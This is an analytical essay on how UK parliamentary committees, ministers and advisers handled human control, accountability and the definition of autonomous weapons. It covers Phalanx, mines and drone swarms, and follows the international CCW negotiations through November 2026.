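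The ministry accepted the word "control" but kept its old standard of human involvement as the means of achieving it. The defence minister Lord Minto told the Lords in April 2024 that there would always be context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control". But involvement does not always give people control. The ministry's list of controls includes reports and investigations after an attack, which may prevent the next mistake but cannot control an attack that is already over. The list also includes setting a system's limits and monitoring it during use, which can control an attack. The ministry did not say how much of this limit-setting and monitoring a weapon must have.

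An earlier witness to the committee had found the ministry's phrase promising but said the work on what it meant had "yet to be done", according to UK Parliament. The ministry's own ethics panel met on 25 January 2024 with Copinger-Symes present. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record the view that more work was still needed to understand what "context-appropriate meaningful human control" looks like for different systems. The government published its assurance to the Lords the following month. In March, Copinger-Symes told MPs that people should be involved close to any decision to kill, a clearer test than anything in the government's response.

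### Who answers for an attack

Lincoln told the committee that humans would "always be accountable for the actions they take", however technology enabled them. If Phalanx shot down a civilian helicopter that had strayed towards a warship, the people involved would include the engineers who chose which speeds counted as a threat, the testers who approved that choice, the captain who switched the gun on, and the operator who had three seconds to stop it. Each would be accountable for their own actions, but an inquiry might find that they had all acted reasonably. Perhaps no individual would then have to answer for the death, although Britain still would as a state.

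According to a report for PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, a person who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon is legally the criminal, and the weapon is the tool. This rule works if the captain meant to hit the helicopter, but it is much less useful when the death results from several small misjudgements by people who never met.

The ministry answered that defence already knows how to divide responsibility, citing the chain of command, rules of engagement and "duty holding", under which named people are responsible for managing risks to life. This is a fair point, since military accidents often have several causes and investigators do manage to sort them out, but to do so they need to know who decided what. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) record that in September 2023, eight days after the hearing, panel members warned that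 risk management had to continue when a project changed hands, for instance from its developers to the forces using it.

By May 2024 every defence organisation was nominating a senior officer to be accountable for AI ethics. These officers were to build the right culture across their organisations, but would not be answerable for a particular piece of equipment, such as a helicopter.

The problem also affects systems that only advise people. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in December 2025 Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the panel that a false output from such a system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Users therefore need to be able to challenge it. Panel members wanted ways for people to disagree with the machine, and suggested that future doctrine look at how to record which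 AI systems had informed the many small decisions before an attack. Lincoln's assurance would depend on such records, and his department's advisers were still discussing how to keep them more than two years after he gave it.

### Parliament, the public and the ethics panel

Lord Clement-Jones asked how the ministry knew what the public would accept. Cartlidge answered that elections settle such questions, and said he did not know what the polling showed. Lord Lisvane disputed the suggestion that a general election authorises every policy that follows it.

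The committee asked the government to engage with the public, and to give Parliament enough time and information to scrutinise military AI. The ministry said parliamentary accountability was of "paramount importance" and promised to share suitable information about secret programmes through appropriate channels. It was less forthcoming about public engagement, saying that defence did not usually hold consultations or polls and relied on experts, events and other people's research. Lisvane complained in the April debate that the government had accepted the principle of accountability to Parliament without showing how it would work.

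The committee had also wanted annual figures for spending on defence AI. The ministry said these were extremely hard to produce because AI was usually one component of a larger system, as in a smartphone. Two months later, Minto still gave the Lords some figures: more than £54 million on AI research in the previous financial year, £115 million over three years, and probably about £400 million on activities beyond pure research. Although the last figure was a rough estimate, it shows that the ministry could have told the committee more.

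To show that it welcomed challenge, the ministry pointed mainly to its AI Ethics Advisory Panel. Lincoln said the panel had met five times since March 2021 and would meet again the following week. He said its members came from defence, industry and academia and included critics of government policy. One of these critics was Richard Moyes, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on the "fire" button. Lincoln also said the panel had spent much of its early time on the ministry's ethical principles. When the Bishop asked whether the panel might help to check how those principles worked in practice, Lincoln said the ministry could reflect on that.

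The panel received little publicity at first. Under the Ministry of Defence's (2020) terms of reference, it could only advise, officials would not publish its minutes, and outside members could not disclose its discussions. Members repeatedly pressed for openness, according to Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023), which appeared just before the hearing. The campaign group had obtained the panel's papers through a freedom of information request and published them.

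At the panel's meeting on 15 September 2023, the ministry agreed to publish future minutes, but it had not yet done so when the committee reported in December. The government said transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee said it had "not found this yet to be the case". The committee asked for the panel's terms, membership, agendas and minutes, and for an annual transparency report. It also asked for the panel's remit to be widened to cover autonomous weapons and the use of the principles in war.

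The government conceded that it had "more to do". By April 2024 it had published the panel's terms, its membership and the minutes of its first six meetings, and it has since published later minutes. It said the panel's remit was already wide enough. It promised only to examine options for the annual report, and the Ministry of Defence's web page for the panel lists terms, membership and minutes. The 2020 terms had also promised to publish members' conflicts of interest, which matters because the panel includes an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems. In May 2024 officials were still planning to collect them.

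The panel remains advisory, so the ministry does not have to follow its advice, though publishing the minutes lets outsiders see what that advice was. One member, Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford, had proposed an ethics board with greater decision-making powers, which could set different thresholds for different levels of risk. Officials said in January 2024 that they were considering her paper.

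The Ministry of Defence's AI ethics advisory panel also meets less often than planned. According to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021), officials expected it to settle into a quarterly cycle, which would have meant about 20 meetings by the end of 2025. It held its eleventh that December, ten months after the tenth, and members asked to meet more often. The ministry's chief scientific adviser was standing in as chair, and officials had yet to confirm a permanent one after a departmental reorganisation.

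## Defining autonomous weapons and the case for new law

Copinger-Symes did not comment on how to define an autonomous weapon. Lord Hamilton put the question to the minister, Cartlidge, and Lincoln added to Cartlidge's reply. Copinger-Symes did not speak again until the discussion had moved on to hostile groups.

Hamilton asked whether anyone could regulate these weapons without defining them. According to the House of Lords transcript, Cartlidge said that defining them was not necessarily difficult, but that a very rigid definition could have unintended consequences, which he did not specify.

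He then read out a definition anyway, the American one that Britain and the United States had used in a joint paper to the UN earlier that year. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...", even if a person is watching and could override it. Cartlidge called the definition helpful but did not adopt it. He said the public was worried about *fully* autonomous weapons, and described the clichéd image of a heavily armed robot rampaging out of control. He assured the committee, as he had the Commons, that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to have any.

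Lincoln was more open to a definition. He thought one was "not necessarily a bad thing" if it was not too constraining, because it helped people discuss a serious subject. He added that part of the argument was about what people wanted a definition for. The purpose matters because a treaty that bans weapons needs a much narrower definition than a ministry deciding which weapons need extra checks, where including too many does little harm.

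Lord Clement-Jones then said he thought NATO had defined "autonomous", though not "autonomous weapon". Cartlidge said "Pass" and did not think NATO had a definition, and Lincoln did not know. Just before the session closed, Cartlidge said he now had NATO's definition, but it was quite long and he would send it by letter. The mix-up matters a little because the committee later understood that this was the definition the government used.

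### What "fully" means

The assurance depends on the word "fully", and the witnesses did not use it consistently. Cartlidge said that Phalanx would be fully autonomous if it could choose to switch itself on and attack. He also said that context-appropriate human involvement meant a weapon was not fully autonomous. Lincoln said the key feature of a fully autonomous weapon was that no human would be accountable for it.

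These tests can give different results. Suppose an officer launches a drone over a city for a week with no limits on what it may attack. The drone passes two of the tests, because it did not switch itself on and the officer is accountable for launching it. But few people would call the officer's involvement appropriate. The ministry also counts design, policy and rules of engagement as human involvement, so every weapon has some. Its assurance is therefore meaningful only if it can say what involvement is enough, and it has not done so in general terms.

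The committee tried to fix this in December 2023 by proposing two definitions, which the Ministry of Defence reprinted in its response:

- A "fully" autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" while its operator does nothing more.
- A "partially" autonomous weapon has "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions", such as identifying, classifying, intercepting or engaging a target.

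The committee said that Britain's lack of a definition of autonomous weapons made it harder to form policy and to take a full part in international talks. Other states had written flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology, and the committee saw no good reason why Britain could not.

### Three weapons

The hearing supplied three cases on which to try the definitions: Phalanx, the anti-tank mine and Lord Fairfax's defensive drone swarm.

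| Weapon | American definition | Committee's "fully autonomous" | The ministry's witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Autonomous, even under supervision | Yes, if destroying a missile is "lethal force" | Not fully autonomous, because people set its limits and switch it on |
| Anti-tank mine | Unclear: does a mine "select" a target? | Unclear: does it "identify" and "select"? | Autonomous or automatic once laid, but people designed it for a specific purpose |
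| Defensive swarm | Autonomous | Yes, if destroying a drone is "lethal force" | Arguably lawful within tight limits, if it is not fully autonomous |

Phalanx is an awkward case for the government because, once the captain switches it on, it finds, chooses and shoots at targets by itself, which is what the committee meant by full autonomy. Its classification depends on the meaning of "lethal force". Shooting down a missile kills nobody, although the same gun could kill the crew of a helicopter. Phalanx is fully autonomous if "lethal" means "able to kill", but only partially autonomous if it means "used against people", since interception is on the committee's second list.

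If the government had accepted the committee's wording, ministers might have had to tell Parliament that the Royal Navy already had a fully autonomous weapon, Phalanx. This would not have caused a scandal, because even some campaigners for a ban accept Phalanx, but the government would have had to rewrite its assurance. It did not give this as a reason for refusing, though someone in the ministry very likely noticed the problem.

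The mine is the simplest of the three weapons and the hardest to classify. A mine that explodes under anything heavy enough, whether a tank or a loaded lorry, can't be called back. It is autonomous if responding to a sensor counts as "selecting" a target, but not if selecting means choosing among things the weapon has detected. Cartlidge asked whether the right word was "autonomous" or "automatic" and suggested that the difference might be semantic. The difference would matter in a treaty, because a ban that used the wider meaning could prohibit a weapon that Britain considers lawful, which supports his warning about unintended consequences.

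Fairfax had asked about a fully autonomous swarm, but Cartlidge assumed the point in dispute by giving an answer that applied only to a swarm that was not fully autonomous. If having a human release the swarm is enough involvement, the swarm is not fully autonomous whatever the drones do next, and Britain could build it without breaking its assurance. If release is not enough, the captain's switch is not enough for Phalanx either, and Phalanx is acceptable only because of the tight limits on its targets. Those limits are the strongest part of the ministry's case, but the assurance does not mention them.

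### The refusal

The Ministry of Defence replied in February 2024 that it respected the committee's argument but did not intend to adopt a definition "at this time". It now argued that people in the international debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. It said such a treaty would threaten British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine, and that adversaries would use it to hold back legitimate research while ignoring it themselves.

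The ministry also objected that the committee's definitions were based on what a weapon could do in one part of its life and left out the controls on it. A ban might then cover a weapon that never acted autonomously in practice. For example, if the Navy bought a gun with an automatic mode, locked that mode off, and required a sailor to approve every shot, the gun could still, in some sense, attack by itself. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but a few extra words could fix it by applying the definition to a weapon as its users have configured it. Cartlidge had made much the same point at the hearing, when he said that the American definition depended on how the whole system was configured, rather than on the most autonomous behaviour it might be capable of.

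The fear of a ban is harder to assess. The United States is a counterexample, since it has an official definition and is still one of the firmest opponents of a treaty. The British government could reply that the United States can resist diplomatic pressure more easily than Britain can, but it gave no example of a country whose own definition had been used against it.

The Ministry of Defence was right that the argument over definitions had become political. The researcher Tom Watts made the same point in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, and thought states were unlikely ever to agree on a definition. But the ministry did not need international agreement to explain its own terms to Parliament, and its 2022 strategy had already divided autonomy into five levels.

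Drone Wars UK thought the government's real reason for refusing to adopt a definition was fear of a treaty, and it was not convinced that existing law already covered the problem. It also mocked the government's mention of Russia, which it took to mean that a definition would leave Britain more exposed to Russian military action, by asking "Really?" That is a little unfair, because the government feared that a definition would lead to a ban that Britain would obey and Russia would not. The weakest part of that argument is the assumption that a definition would lead to a ban.

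### The April 2024 debate

Speaking in the Lords, Browne (*Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, 2024) attacked the ministry's earlier explanation that terms such as "autonomous weapon" had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". He said that making policy without a definition was like making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret and who might not exist. He wanted at least a provisional definition, which the government could change as technology changed.

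He did not think NATO's definition filled the gap. It describes a system that pursues "desired" "goals" within "parameters", possibly in an "unpredictable" way, and he complained that it did not define any of those four words. He also cited two of the committee's expert witnesses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had said that vagueness was damaging co-operation between governments, and Mariarosaria Taddeo had warned that unscrupulous states could develop autonomous weapons without calling them that.

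In the same debate, Clement-Jones (2024) argued, more damagingly for the government, that the lack of a definition "allows for the assertion" that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons. He still welcomed the government's statements that British forces do not use lethal force without human involvement. The two positions are compatible because ministers may well be telling the truth about how British forces behave, even though nobody outside government can check their claim about fully autonomous weapons while that term has no fixed meaning.

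The defence minister replied that defining these weapons would not make their use any more lawful, since IHL already governed them. Minto (2024) repeated the assurance about fully autonomous weapons and later said that the key safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life, "not a definition or document". Browne and Clement-Jones wanted a definition so that they would know what the minister was promising, though he was right that a definition does not make anyone obey the law.

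### Keeping up with opponents

Copinger-Symes gave evidence five months before the refusal and described the competition that the government later cited. Fairfax had asked about hostile non-state groups, and Cartlidge gave the example of Houthi forces in Yemen, who had badly damaged a Saudi frigate with an uncrewed boat, probably a converted fishing skiff, loaded with explosives. Lisvane observed that someone could develop dangerous AI in a garage in Wimbledon, whereas a plutonium plant is visible from space.

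Copinger-Symes called the spread of civilian technologies that people can easily turn into weapons "profound". He said the forces' job was to stop hostile groups from getting ahead, or from staying ahead if they did. Defence had to move as fast as it could while acting responsibly, he said, because "no whistle calls time on this and counts the score". He added that the war in Ukraine had shown how hard it now was to hide, and that the forces would have to find ways to fool the systems looking for them.

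This is a good argument for faster procurement and better defences. It also shows the limits of a treaty, since the people in that garage would ignore it. But it gives little support to the refusal to define terms, because putting definitions in a policy document does not slow down laboratory work. Hostile groups also ignore the existing law of war, and the government rightly does not treat that as a reason for Britain to abandon it.

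On defences against autonomous weapons, Copinger-Symes said that "you do not need an AWS system to counter an AWS system". If so, Britain could give up at least some autonomous weapons without leaving itself defenceless against other people's. However, he did not say which existing defences he meant. If Phalanx is one of them, then by the American definition Britain would be using an autonomous weapon to counter autonomous weapons. Lincoln's example of the Patriot missile system suggests that some defences will have to react faster than a person can. A treaty that banned them would do real harm, which is a reason to define its terms first and draft it carefully.

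### Is the existing law enough?

The committee also wanted swift agreement on an effective international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Minto rejected this, saying it would be "a gift to our adversaries". Cartlidge had told the committee that IHL was the best way to regulate these weapons because its principles were more than 150 years old and widely understood and accepted among countries.

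Existing law already makes it a crime for an officer to send a drone to kill civilians, whether he steers it or lets it find them. But international humanitarian law does not state how long a weapon may search for targets without supervision or how large an area it may cover, and supporters of a treaty want rules on such limits.

Britain accepts that some other weapons need specific laws as well as general ones. The United Kingdom's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), calls the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions a "crucial part" of humanitarian disarmament and says the country will encourage more states to join them. The government therefore needs a reason to treat autonomous weapons differently. The best available reason is that a cluster bomb is a recognisable object, while autonomy is a feature that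 software can add to almost anything. This makes autonomous weapons hard to define, but that is a reason to work on a definition.

At the hearing Clement-Jones found it strange that Britain seemed to be keeping its ethical principles to itself instead of trying to put them into a wider agreement. Cartlidge spoke at some length about Ukraine. Clement-Jones said he did not disagree with a word of it, but that it did not answer his question. Lincoln said Britain was promoting its approach through NATO, the Five Eyes allies and a summit in The Hague. The NATO and Five Eyes countries mostly agree with Britain already.

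The government prefers to hold wider international talks in the GGE, the CCW's expert forum, where decisions need consensus. Browne told Cartlidge that Russia had used this rule as a veto and that more than 90 countries now wanted binding rules. Cartlidge accepted that Russia was a problem, but said international law had to rest on consensus and that the talks were making progress.

### The talks up to November 2026

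Two months after the hearing, the convention's members strengthened the GGE's mandate, instructing it to write, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Dutch chair produced a draft known as the rolling text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

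Britain did not join the statement of September 2025. The campaign group Article 36, named after the same treaty article as the legal review, pointed this out in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* and noted that Britain had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair in a United Nations (2026) transcript of a preparatory meeting. In October, 50 states including Ireland, France and Germany proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a protocol. Britain did not back this call either, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

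The decision fell to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. Campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The convention has only 128 members, so that count must include countries with no say in its decisions. Midway through the week, the campaign's count was lower, at 98 (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That was still a large majority, but the convention decides by consensus, so a single objection could block an instrument.

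Most states had supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that favours new law. Løvold writes that by about 2 a.m. on the Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the same outcome: two more years of discussion, a possible accord by 2028, and no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

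This outcome counts against the claim that a treaty would help Britain's adversaries, because Russia, the adversary the government had named, worked hard to prevent one. The government's fear has some basis, since Russia might break a treaty that Britain kept. But Moscow evidently thought that binding rules would disadvantage it in some way. The episode also shows the drawback of relying on the CCW, where Russia can block any rule that would constrain it.

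### Britain's position now

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 has changed the tone more than the policy. In its working paper of November 2025, the United Kingdom praised the rolling text as the best opportunity for the GGE to fulfil its mandate and still considered the CCW the best forum. It wanted to use the text as a basis for "further discussions and deliberations", which is more cautious than the "negotiations" that the 42 countries were ready to begin. In the paper, the United Kingdom neither repeats Minto's flat opposition to a new instrument nor supports a binding treaty. The conference decided by consensus, so British diplomats did not block the result, but it is unclear what they argued for in the closed meetings of November 2026.

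The government also does not appear to have adopted a national definition, although Browne, who had pressed hardest for one, is a Labour peer. Its paper lists "characterisation", the diplomats' word for describing what counts as an autonomous weapon, among the key issues still to discuss. Working on a description abroad while declining to adopt one at home has some logic, because Britain can negotiate the meaning of a term together with the rules attached to it.

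The experts' report of September 2026 may already have partly settled the definition. According to Bot Mutiny, which relays the Guardian's account, the report describes autonomous weapons as those able to identify, select and engage a target "without the need to refer the issue to a human being". This description doesn't include the words "fully" or "lethal force". Under it, Phalanx and Fairfax's swarm would both count as autonomous weapons, but it would remain unclear whether the mine does.
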